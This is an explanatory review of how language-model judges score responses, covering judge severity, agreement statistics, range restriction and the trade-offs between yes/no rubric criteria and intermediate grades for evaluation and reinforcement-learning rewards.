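*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) examines a judge that spread its scores too widely. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the original names are lost, which makes the code hard to read. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote such code with descriptive names and comments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated both versions from 1 to 5. One human volunteer, who did not know the study's hypotheses, rated 20 of the pairs.

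For overall usefulness, the volunteer gave the raw code an average of 3.00 and the rewritten code 4.25. The judge gave them 1.30 and 4.75, a gap of 3.45 points, which is 2.8 times the volunteer's gap of 1.25. Most of the extra gap comes from the raw code, which the judge scored 1.70 points lower than the volunteer did. The judge's average offset over all 40 ratings is only −0.60, because it scored the rewritten code 0.50 points higher than the volunteer did, which partly cancels the lower scores for the raw code.

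The Spearman correlation between the judge and the volunteer was 0.77, but this may reflect little more than a shared preference for rewritten code. Half of the 40 items are raw code and half are rewritten. If two raters placed every rewritten function above every raw one, with no ties, and ordered the functions within each half at random, their Spearman correlation would still average 0.75.

The volunteer had no experience of reverse engineering, and on four pairs rated twice, the scores matched exactly only 25% of the time. The judge also came from the same developer as the model that rewrote the code. Asjad therefore reports that the two disagree about the size of the improvement, without claiming that the judge is wrong. The judge's gap was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs.

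### Two tests that select the same judges

*Judge's Verdict* tested many more judges. It had 54 language models and three human annotators compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and give each no credit, half credit or full credit. Of the models, 36 reached the required Pearson correlation of 0.80. The study then compared each remaining model's average kappa with the three annotators to the annotators' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. A model failed if it fell more than one standard deviation below that average, and 27 of the 36 passed.

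A correlation threshold of 0.825 would have selected the same 27 judges as the paper's kappa test, because the nine judges that failed the test had the lowest correlations among the 36, from 0.800 to 0.823. The paper still concludes that correlation alone is not enough to validate a judge, but its example of a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45 is hypothetical. A reference answer and three clearly defined levels probably leave little room for one judge to be stricter than another.

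### Twelve judges and the same essays

Essay marking leaves much more room for scores to differ. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models from four providers mark 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judges marked each of five competencies from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total out of 1,000. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting data, although no outside body confirmed the date of the plan.

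The simplest estimate of a judge's severity is the difference between its average score and the average human score. Sunkavalli also used a many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for comparing human examiners:

$$\log\frac{P_{k}}{P_{k-1}}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_d-\rho_r-\tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that a judge gives level $k$ rather than the level below it. These odds rise with the quality of the essay, $\theta_n$, and fall with the severity of the judge, $\alpha_j$. The other terms represent the scoring run, the difficulty of the competency and the difficulty of reaching level $k$. The human score has a severity of zero by definition.

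Human examiners usually mark different essays, so the statistical model has to distinguish a harsh examiner from a batch of weak essays. Here every judge marked every essay three times, and ranking the judges by their average scores gave the same order of severity as the model.

Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. The 219-point gap between them works out to 44 points per competency, more than a full step on the scale. Yet their correlations with the human scores were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, which could not have shown how much the judges differed in severity.

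The human scores are a weak reference because they come from essay-correction websites that publish one score per essay and don't identify the raters. This makes it uncertain which judges are too strict, but it doesn't affect the spread between them. For a better human benchmark, Sunkavalli used 1,400 essays from ASAP, an English collection in which two trained raters marked each essay. The raters' averages differed by 0.7 to 1.0% of the scale, depending on the essay set, while the highest and lowest averages among 11 judges differed by 15 to 33%. Eleven judges would naturally span a wider range than two raters, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was also 8 to 15 times that of the raters.

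A judge's severity depends partly on the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to strict stayed much the same (Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, was 0.89). Rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably, with a tau of 0.56.

### What severity does to absolute scores

Severity matters most when a score has a fixed meaning. With a pass mark of 600 out of 1,000, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. On one set of ASAP essays, Sunkavalli took one trained rater's decisions as correct and set the pass mark at 4 out of 6. The judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86% of all the essays, with a median of 66%, while the other trained rater wrongly failed 4%.

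Replacing a judge with a newer version can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the ENEM essays 133 points lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, although its correlation with the human scores was slightly higher (0.53 against 0.51). A school that switched versions between two year groups would see a large fall in marks even if the students wrote equally well. Quadratic-weighted kappa did fall, from 0.36 to 0.25, but a lower kappa doesn't show whether the new version is stricter or more lenient.

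A judge's severity can also vary with the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Errors in the human scores would produce some of this pattern even if the judges were equally strict with all essays. To account for this, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by one rater's scores and measured the judges against the other rater's. The pattern remained on two of the four essay sets, disappeared on one and reversed on another. A judge's average offset can therefore misstate how strict it is near a particular pass mark.

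Sunkavalli also tested whether severity changes which judge looks best, by estimating each judge's offset on a random half of the essays and subtracting it from the judge's scores on the other half. The judges were ranked by quadratic-weighted kappa before and after this correction. Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap was only 0.029. Randomly reassigning the corrections among the judges gave a 95% threshold of 0.107, so the swaps could easily be due to chance.

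This test could detect only very large changes. The best and worst judges differed by 0.20 in kappa across all the essays, so a swap had to cover more than half of that range to count as evidence. The result does not show that developers can ignore severity when they choose a judge by its kappa.

### Low correlation between nearly identical scores

The opposite problem arises when nearly all responses are good. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested language models' advice on 30 management scenarios. A judge scored how well the advice respected the stated constraints, how far an experienced executive would agree with it, how practical it was and how well it justified its recommendation. Human experts also scored some of it. Nearly all the scores were close to the maximum, and the experts' scores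 correlated with one another at only 0.158.

Suppose two experts score ten answers from 1 to 5. Each gives nine answers a 5 and one answer a 4, but they give the 4 to different answers. They agree exactly on eight answers and differ by one point on the other two, so the mean absolute error is only 0.2 points. Yet their Pearson correlation, quadratic-weighted kappa and Lin's coefficient are all −0.11, because all three compare the disagreements with the spread of the scores.

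This is called range restriction. If two experts make independent errors of the same size, their correlation equals the share of the variance in their ratings that reflects real differences in quality. With an error variance of 0.25, the correlation is 0.80 when quality has a variance of 1 and 0.17 when it has a variance of 0.05. The experts are equally accurate in both cases, but the items in the second sample differ very little in quality.

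A judge with a low correlation on such a sample may therefore be as good as the experts, but its small errors don't prove that it is. A judge that gave every answer a 5 would match each expert in the example on nine of the ten answers, and it would also give bad advice a 5. Testing whether a judge can recognise bad advice requires a sample that includes some.

### Agreement with an averaged panel

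Many studies compare a judge with the average of several experts and then point out that the experts agree less with one another. This comparison favours the judge, because averaging removes much of the error in individual ratings. If any two experts correlate at $\rho$ and their errors are independent, another expert of the same quality will correlate with the average of $k$ experts at

$$\sqrt{\rho\cdot\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

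With 12 experts and $\rho=0.50$, this gives 0.68. A judge that correlates with the panel's average at 0.60 therefore does worse than a thirteenth expert would, even though the experts correlate with one another at only 0.50.

Averaging the judges as well raises the correlation further. Suppose any two experts correlate at 0.50, any two judges do too, and a single judge correlates with a single expert at 0.40. The average of 14 judges would then correlate with the average of 12 experts at 0.74.

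The rice study compares panels of these sizes, and its individual judges were much less consistent than the panel average suggests. Gemini 3.0 Pro picked a best version within one round of the experts' choice on seven of the eight sets of scores (the seven criteria and their average). Claude Sonnet 4, which had written the advice, did so on only one.

A judge can agree with individual experts more than the experts agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict*, Mixtral 8x22B had an average kappa of 0.813 with the annotators, compared with 0.801 between annotators. Random errors by either annotator lower their agreement, so a judge that makes fewer random errors can score higher. But a judge that reproduces the majority view also reproduces the majority's mistakes, including those a single expert would have caught. *Judge's Verdict* leaves open whether its most consistent judges are more reliable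 or miss distinctions that cause reasonable people to disagree.

A fairer test compares both the judge and a human rater with the same target. On the ASAP essays, the best judge for each set correlated with one trained rater at 0.51 to 0.69, while the other rater correlated with that rater at 0.62 to 0.77. A judge had a higher correlation than the human on one of the four sets, 0.69 compared with 0.62. Even on that set, every judge's average score was below the raters' average, by 1% to 25% of the scale.

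### Which measure each use needs

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found that researchers commonly use Cohen's kappa or an intraclass correlation for ordinal ratings and a Pearson or Spearman correlation for continuous scores. The purpose of a score is a better basis for choosing a measure than its type, because an offset that is harmless for one purpose can make the score unusable for another.

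A judge used to rank systems must put their average scores in the same order as experts do. An offset shared by every system doesn't change that order, and random errors on individual responses largely average out. An offset that favours one system can change it, as the first and last versions of the rice advice show. Researchers should therefore check the order of each pair of systems they intend to compare, as well as the overall rank correlation.

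When a judge's scores are used with a pass mark, evaluators need to compare its pass and fail decisions with experts' and measure the rates of wrong passes and wrong fails. A correlation or an average offset can't provide these rates. The sample should include plenty of responses near the mark, where small scoring errors change the outcome.

Anyone who reports the size of an improvement needs to compare the gap between the systems' judge scores with the gap between their expert scores. This requires expert scores for the weaker system too, since the judge and the volunteer differed most on that system when scoring decompiled code.

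A judge used to reward a policy must agree with experts on how responses to the same prompt compare. Group normalisation cancels a constant offset in the judge's scores, and it also cancels uniform stretching or compression unless the denominator has a minimum. Pearson correlation ignores the same changes, so it suits this use if researchers calculate it separately for each prompt. Training that uses only the order of responses needs only rank agreement. A correlation across all prompts can be high just because the judge and experts agree on which prompts led to good answers. Responses to a single prompt are often similar in quality, so range restriction lowers the correlation within each prompt.

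Compression that affects only some criteria changes how much each criterion contributes to the reward, so it does not cancel. In the rice study, the language models' clarity scores hardly varied between versions. If a reward averaged the seven criteria, clarity would have almost no influence on which version received the highest reward, even though it had the same weight as the others.

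## The case for yes/no criteria

A judge that answers only yes or no cannot cluster its scores at the middle levels of a scale or avoid the top one. If a judge and an expert mean different things by a 3 out of 5, developers can replace that rating with several narrower yes/no questions, each of which leaves less to interpret. The response can still earn partial credit, because its score is the share of criteria it meets.

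*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses yes/no criteria to mark language models' written answers to Brazilian university entrance exams. One question asks what ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, does in muscle contraction. The official answer is that it supplies the energy that separates the cross-bridges between two proteins, actin and myosin. A language model split this into three criteria, which check whether an answer says that ATP supplies energy, mentions the separation of the cross-bridges, and names actin and myosin. An answer that leaves out only the separation meets two of the three and scores 6.67 out of 10.

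The judge has to justify each verdict by citing the relevant passage of the answer. Anyone who disputes the score of 6.67 can find the verdict that lowered it and check that verdict against the answer, whereas a holistic score of 7 gives an auditor little to check.

Two reviewers applied the same criteria to 55 answers, giving 200 verdicts each. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.82), and the judge agreed with them on 89.5% and 87.0% (kappa 0.69 and 0.64). The percentages overstate how well the judge did. An agreement of 94.5% with a kappa of 0.82 implies that the reviewers gave one verdict, presumably "met", about four times in five, so a judge that always answered "met" would have matched them about 80% of the time.

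Yes/no verdicts can also be very stable. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) collected three independent verdicts for each response and criterion, and on average only 1.27% differed from the majority. The judge was therefore consistent, which is necessary for accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

Adding up yes/no verdicts gives the policy many possible rewards. With 20 equally weighted criteria, a response can earn any of 21 totals, and unequal weights allow more. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these intermediate totals help most early in training, when nearly every response is imperfect and an all-or-nothing reward would give a bad response the same score as a half-good one. Their judge can give each criterion any mark from zero to its full weight, but the argument also applies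 to yes/no marks.

### Two levels and three levels in ResearchRubrics

The most direct evidence for yes/no marks comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports. It has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 criteria per prompt. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them, and a third made final changes. All had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the prompt's subject. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, and those with negative weights describe faults.

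Systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity answered every prompt, producing 303 reports. Nine annotators and three judges marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Sharma and colleagues then measured agreement with macro F1. For each type of verdict, precision is the share of the judge's verdicts that the annotators also gave, and recall is the share of the annotators' verdicts that the judge also gave. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 averages it across the types of verdict, weighting rare and common types equally. The ranges below cover the three systems' reports.

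| Judge | Macro F1, two levels | Macro F1, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.717–0.732 | 0.538–0.553 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.718–0.742 | 0.527–0.532 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.721–0.760 | 0.557–0.567 |

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues cite a macro F1 of 0.709 for HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations with physician-written criteria. The two figures come from different responses and annotators, so ResearchRubrics' slightly higher score doesn't show that its judges are better.

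Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit introduces ambiguity without distinguishing responses any better. But they describe the two-level condition as merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Merging two levels removes every disagreement about which of the two applies, even if the judge is no better at marking.

The effect on macro F1 can be large. The three systems' scores fell by 6 to 8 percentage points when partial verdicts stopped earning half credit, so these verdicts covered roughly 12 to 16% of the available weight. The table below gives invented counts for 100 criteria, with 14 partial verdicts on each side.

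| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators: satisfied | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Annotators: partial | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Annotators: not satisfied | 6 | 4 | 18 |

With three levels, F1 is 0.79 for "satisfied", 0.21 for "partial" and 0.65 for "not satisfied", an average of 0.55. Merging "partial" and "not satisfied" leaves F1 at 0.79 for "satisfied" and gives 0.70 for the merged category, an average of 0.74. Both averages fall within the published ranges, although the underlying verdicts are the same. Exact agreement rises much less, from 67 to 75 verdicts. Most of the gain in macro F1 comes from dropping the "partial" category, which had the lowest F1 and counted for a third of the average.

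Guessing also scores higher with fewer levels. If a judge gave verdicts at random in the same proportions as the annotators, its macro F1 would be about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. That difference is 0.17, and the average difference in the published results is 0.19.

Annotators and judges may well agree least about partial success. But to show that yes/no marking is more accurate, a study would have to ask the judges yes/no questions from the start and compare both formats with the same expert marks. In the invented example, the judge's three-level marks differ from the annotators' marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 by 0.22 on average. Converting the judge's partial marks to zeros increases the average difference to 0.25, even though the yes/no format has the higher macro F1.

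There is also little evidence on whether yes/no or partial-credit scoring is better at telling systems apart. Google's system came first, OpenAI's second and Perplexity's third under both schemes. The gap between first and third was 11 points with partial credit and 13 without it, but three systems are too few for a reliable comparison.

How developers word a criterion can matter as much as the number of levels. When Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's macro F1 rose by 0.01 to 0.03 with two levels and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three. When they had a language model expand and rephrase the criteria, macro F1 with two levels fell by about 0.20, to between 0.51 and 0.56, which is barely above guessing. A yes/no format therefore does not make a badly worded criterion easy to judge.

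### How far errors average out

If a judge makes some errors in a response's favour and others against it, adding up many verdicts cancels part of the error. Suppose each mark equals the correct mark plus an error that averages zero and has variance $t$. If the errors are independent, Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the error in the weighted average is

$$t\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(\frac{w_j}{W}\right)^2=\frac{t}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{W^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

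where $M$ is the number of criteria and $W$ the total weight. With equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ equals $M$, so 20 criteria reduce the variance to a twentieth. Unequal weights make the averaging less effective. The seven criteria for the bicarbonate answer have a total weight of 5.3 and squared weights that sum to 4.37, so they are worth 5.3² / 4.37, or 6.4 equally weighted criteria.

Bhattarai and colleagues add that correlated errors don't average away. To see how much this matters, suppose that the criteria have equal weights and the errors on any two of them correlate at $r$. The variance of the average then contains $M$ terms of $t/M^2$ from the individual errors and $M(M-1)$ terms of $rt/M^2$ from the pairs:

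$$\frac{Mt+M(M-1)rt}{M^2}=t\left(r+\frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

As $M$ grows, the second part shrinks towards zero but the first part stays. The table shows how many independent criteria would give the same variance.

| Criteria in the rubric | $r=0$ | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a rubric with 20 criteria is worth about three independent ones, and expanding it to 100 adds almost nothing.

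Errors correlate when something about the response affects several verdicts. A confident tone may lead the judge to give the response the benefit of the doubt on every criterion, or the judge may misread a paragraph that three criteria depend on. These errors differ between responses to the same prompt, so group normalisation does not remove them as it would an error that is the same for every response.

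After accounting for the overall quality of each response, Yazdani and colleagues looked for pairs of criteria whose verdicts still moved together more than chance would explain. The share of such pairs was within 0.7 percentage points of the chance rate when the wording was least similar, and 3.4 to 11.9 points above it when the wording was most similar. Two criteria that restate one requirement therefore add less information than their number suggests. These figures measure dependence between verdicts, not errors, so they don't supply a value for $r$. Estimating $r$ would require expert verdicts on many criteria for the same responses.

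The averaging argument also depends on the assumption that a single holistic score is as noisy as a single yes/no mark. It may be much less noisy, because a wrong yes/no verdict is wrong by the whole scale. If a judge gets 10% of yes/no verdicts wrong, close to the rate at which the BLUEX v2 judge disagreed with the reviewers, the error variance of one mark is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A holistic score from 1 to 10 whose error has a standard deviation of one point has an error variance of (1/9)² = 0.012 once rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Matching that would take an average over more than seven yes/no criteria with independent errors. If the errors had a correlation of 0.3, no number of criteria would be enough, because the variance of the average can't fall below 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. But a holistic score whose error has a standard deviation of three points would be noisier than a single yes/no mark,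 so only a test against experts can settle which format is more accurate.

### One rubric or many parts

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, ran such a comparison. They used five models as judges, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on four sets of expert-graded responses:

- 235 persuasive essays by school students, scored from 1 to 6
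- 596 chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored from 0 to 3 by adding three human verdicts
- answers to 48 questions on biology techniques, each with its own list of 1 to 22 items
- records of language-model agents trying to order DNA sequences, scored from 0 to 6.

In the single-rubric method, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one score. In the list-of-items method, which is the yes/no approach, the judge marks each element of the answer as 0 or 1 in a separate call, and the score is the sum of the marks. In a third method, criteria decomposition, another language model turns the rubric into a hierarchy of weighted subcriteria.

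Criteria decomposition consistently did worse than the simpler methods. The list of items had no consistent advantage over the single rubric, though Dev and colleagues suggest it may help small models or tasks with long lists. They recommend the single rubric as the default.

Their main figure is a reduction in normalised mean absolute error of 9 to 25 percentage points with the single rubric, relative to baseline judges that also used single-rubric prompts. Those baselines were Prometheus, a family of small open-weight models trained for grading, and GPT-4.1 nano. The comparison therefore mostly shows the benefit of a stronger judge, and does not measure how much worse scoring gets when a rubric is split up.

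Criteria decomposition also had a disadvantage that carefully written criteria don't share. Dev and colleagues chose its weights using 85 synthetic examples, which GPT-4.1 wrote and another language model scored, with a human check at the end. The weights may therefore match the scoring model's ratings better than the experts' judgments. On the essays, the experts had given a holistic score, which a sum of separate marks can match only if the experts formed their overall impression by adding up the same parts.

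The results are evidence against the idea that splitting a judgement into parts always makes it more accurate. They are weaker evidence about criteria that experts write for a particular question, as physicians did for HealthBench. The biology questions come closest to that case, but there are only 48 of them. Dev and colleagues also left out reasoning models, and the models they used as judges are now several generations old.

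### The cut-off between yes and no

A yes/no judge marks partial success as yes or no depending on where it sets the cut-off. The bicarbonate answer, which half met two criteria, scored 0.51 with both marked no and 0.64 with half credit. A more lenient judge with the same opinion of the answer would mark both yes and give it 4.1 / 5.3 = 0.77.

Two judges with different cut-offs give the same reward to an answer that clearly meets some criteria and clearly fails the rest, but very different rewards to an answer that partly meets many of them. Because this gap varies between responses to the same prompt, group normalisation can't cancel it as it would a constant offset.

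*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a study that trained language models to write research plans, shows how far apart two cut-offs can be. The researchers used a language model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. For each of 100 goals, three machine-learning experts compared a plan from the original model with one from the trained model and marked each criterion as satisfied or not. The table compares three judges with the majority of the experts, and each range covers the two sets of plans.

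| Judge | Share accepted, where experts accepted | Share rejected, where experts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 22–29% | 95–98% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31–34% | 96–98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46–49% | 89–91% |

The judges rejected nearly everything the experts rejected, but also more than half of what the experts accepted. The agreement rates imply that the experts accepted about 80% of the criteria by majority vote, while the judges accepted between 25 and 30%.

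The judges and the experts followed different rules. For each criterion, the judges had to list which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan broke. The guidelines covered problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost, and a single breach meant the plan failed the criterion. The experts were generally lenient and marked a criterion as met if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what should count as a yes, and it does not show that the judges misread the plans. Both groups accepted more of the trained model's plans than of the original model's.

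Some of this strictness was deliberate. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own hardware were often too lenient when marking criteria directly, so during training they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses first. Changing the prompt can therefore move the cut-off even if the criteria stay the same.

The BLUEX v2 judge made the opposite error. When it disagreed with the reviewers, it usually marked as met a criterion that they did not. This leniency is more striking because the reviewers seem to have accepted about four-fifths of the criteria, which gave the judge far more opportunities to reject a good answer than to accept a bad one. The judge was still lenient after Santos and colleagues refined its prompt by studying its disagreements with human annotations. They consider leniency preferable to severity in a benchmark that ranks models. That holds only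 if the judge is about equally lenient to every model, but a model that writes many half-right answers has more to gain from leniency than one that writes few.

Supporters of yes/no criteria can reply that if a response can half meet a criterion, the criterion is too broad. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires an explanation of why treatment starts with a partial correction. Developers could split it into "recommends a partial correction" and "says that this avoids overcorrecting", and the answer would clearly meet the first and fail the second. A criterion can also state a cut-off, for example by requiring at least two named risks.

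Splitting a criterion works well for content that is either present or absent, but less well for qualities such as sound reasoning. Goel and colleagues found that the three judges agreed fairly well with one another on whether a plan handled everything in a criterion, with a kappa of about 0.57 to 0.63. Kappa was below 0.35 on whether the plan had overlooked flaws or justified its approach well. These were all yes/no decisions, so the format had not removed the need for interpretation. Each split also adds a criterion worded much like the last, which makes correlated errors more likely.

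### Weighting verdicts by what they reveal

Yazdani and colleagues point out that even with accurate verdicts, a plain weighted sum can give the same total to two responses that meet different criteria. The fixed points for each criterion reflect how much it should count, but not how well it separates the policy's current responses. In their data, between 52 and 81% of the criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, so in a plain sum they did not affect which response scored highest.

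Their alternative, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from the statistics of exams, where some questions are harder than others and some distinguish strong students from weak ones better. It assumes that each response has an overall quality $z$ and that its chance of meeting criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z)=\Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which a response has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $a_j$ sets how steeply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network predicts both from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update its predictions during training. The reward is the value of $z$ that best fits all the verdicts, under a prior that places most responses near zero.

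Suppose a rubric has an easy, a medium and a hard criterion, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. All have a discrimination of 1, and the prior on quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One response meets the easy and medium criteria, and another meets the medium and hard ones. If each criterion is worth the same number of points, both score 2/3. Under the model, the first response has an estimated quality of 0.34 and the second 0.25, because the second gains from meeting the hard criterion but loses more by failing the easy one.

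This method left 2 to 58% fewer ties between responses than fixed points did in all 12 combinations of dataset and policy that Yazdani and colleagues examined. The benefit for trained policies was less consistent. One met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than with fixed points, while two others hardly changed. The estimates can also be used to choose which criteria are worth judging. Judging fewer criteria saves money, because long rubrics are expensive when each criterion needs a separate judge call. It also saves time, because judging was the slowest stage of training in every condition they timed.

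The method partly compensates for a badly placed cut-off. If a judge is too strict on one criterion, few responses meet it, so the model assigns it a high difficulty and failing it lowers a response's score less. But two responses on the same side of the cut-off still get the same verdict, so no weighting can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure on that criterion.

Rubric Response Theory also assumes that all the criteria reflect a single quality, so that better responses are more likely to meet each one. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs, such as completeness against brevity, may need more than one quality. An important criterion can also be only weakly related to the rest of the answer. If good and bad medical answers were about equally likely to include a safety warning, the model would give that criterion a low discrimination, and it would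 hardly affect the reward even if a physician had given it the most points.

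## The case for keeping intermediate grades

Yes/no verdicts give a near miss on a criterion the same score as a complete failure, however developers weight them. Supporters of intermediate grades would therefore keep at least one grade between no credit and full credit. They argue that a policy should receive some credit for improving from a complete failure to a near miss, and that developers who see only passes and fails will miss some changes in its behaviour.

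Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the judge rates how well they meet a criterion at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a pass mark of 0.7, all four fail. If this criterion is the only source of reward, the four rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from them. If ratings above 0.35 get half credit, the rewards become 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and group normalisation turns them into advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training favours the two higher-rated responses, although it still treats 0.5 and 0.65 alike.

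Yazdani and colleagues found that ties like this are common. Half credit would break some of these ties, but not those where every response either fully meets the criterion or misses it entirely. The verdicts alone don't show how many ties are of each kind.

### What a single cut-off hides

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, works out which changes cannot show up in pass/fail verdicts. Cole assumes that each verdict on a criterion depends on a latent score, an unreported score on a continuous scale. The judge passes the response on that criterion if the latent score is above a cut-off.

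Now suppose that training changes the policy's responses so that every latent score moves away from the cut-off, in proportion to its distance from it. With a cut-off of $\tau$ and a stretch factor of $d$, a score of $s$ becomes

$$s'=\tau+d\,(s-\tau)$$

The table applies a 1.5-fold stretch to three responses with a pass mark of 0.7. The last column adds a second cut-off at 0.35, above which a response earns half credit.

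| Latent score before | Latent score after | Pass/fail mark, before and after | Three-grade mark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Both failing responses got worse, but no pass/fail verdict changed. The first response's fall from 0.4 to 0.25 crosses the second cut-off, so the average mark drops from 0.67 to 0.50. The other response's fall from 0.6 to 0.55 doesn't affect the average, because that response stays within the same grade.

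A factor below 1 pulls scores towards the cut-off instead. If $d$ is 0.5, the two failing responses rise to 0.55 and 0.65 and the passing response falls to 0.8, but the pass/fail results don't change.

Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because the stretch leaves every verdict unchanged, and with them the pass rates and how often any two criteria pass together. Another yes/no criterion adds information about the responses, but it also adds another scale that can be stretched without changing any verdict.

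### Why a second cut-off removes the stretch

Cole's theorem applies to latent scores that follow a normal, or Gaussian, distribution. If the scores on one criterion have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of responses that fail is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\tau-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The failure rate therefore reveals only how many standard deviations separate the mean from the cut-off. A stretch multiplies both the distance and the standard deviation by $d$, which cancels.

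With two cut-offs, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, there are two such ratios. Let $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ be the mean and standard deviation after training. If the share of responses in each grade has not changed, then

$$\frac{\tau_1-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\tau_1-\mu'}{\sigma'},\qquad \frac{\tau_2-\mu}{\sigma}=\frac{\tau_2-\mu'}{\sigma'}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $(\tau_2-\tau_1)/\sigma=(\tau_2-\tau_1)/\sigma'$. The standard deviations must therefore be equal, as must the means, and the only stretch that fits is $d=1$.

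For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the pass mark is 0.7, so 16% of responses pass. Stretching the scores 1.5-fold around the pass mark changes the mean to 0.4 and the standard deviation to 0.3, and 16% still pass. But the share below a second cut-off at 0.35 rises from 23% to 43%.

For several criteria at once, let $\mu$ and $\tau$ be lists of means and cut-offs, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of the scores' variances and covariances. Cole proves that two Gaussian distributions produce the same pass/fail verdicts, including every combination across criteria, exactly when

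$$\mu'-\tau=D(\mu-\tau),\qquad \Sigma'=D\Sigma D$$

Here $D$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive stretch factor for each criterion. The factor must be 1 for any criterion with three or more grades. For a pass/fail criterion, it can still differ from 1, even if all the other criteria have three grades.

If the scores are Gaussian, the two cut-offs between three grades already determine their mean and standard deviation, so a fourth grade does not remove any more of the stretch in the scale. A fourth grade can reveal some movement in the cut-offs that three grades hide, but it adds another cut-off that has to stay fixed, and estimating its position requires enough responses on both sides. If the scores are not Gaussian, the scale can also be distorted between the cut-offs even when the cut-offs stay fixed, and no finite number of grades rules this out.

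### Fourteen constructed stretches

Cole trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on competition mathematics (MATH), college-level science (SciBench) and health conversations (HealthBench). A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored each response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of seven criteria (four for HealthBench). Scores of 0.5 made up 16.6% of the total on MATH and 17.0% on SciBench.

For MATH and SciBench, Cole estimated the latent distributions from 8,192 early responses to each dataset, then stretched one criterion at a time, making 14 stretches. Cole measured the effect with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probability of each possible pattern of grades. In the example above, the no-credit share rises by 0.21 and the half-credit share falls by 0.21, so the distance is 0.21.

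With pass/fail verdicts, all 14 distances were zero. With three grades and a 1.5-fold stretch, the distances ranged from 0.023 to 0.115. These differences are small, but a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect each at least 96.5% of the time from 1,024 responses, the number the policy generated in a single training step. That detection rate is a best case, because the test compared two distributions that Cole had specified exactly. A developer monitoring a real training run would have to estimate the original distribution and would not know the new one.

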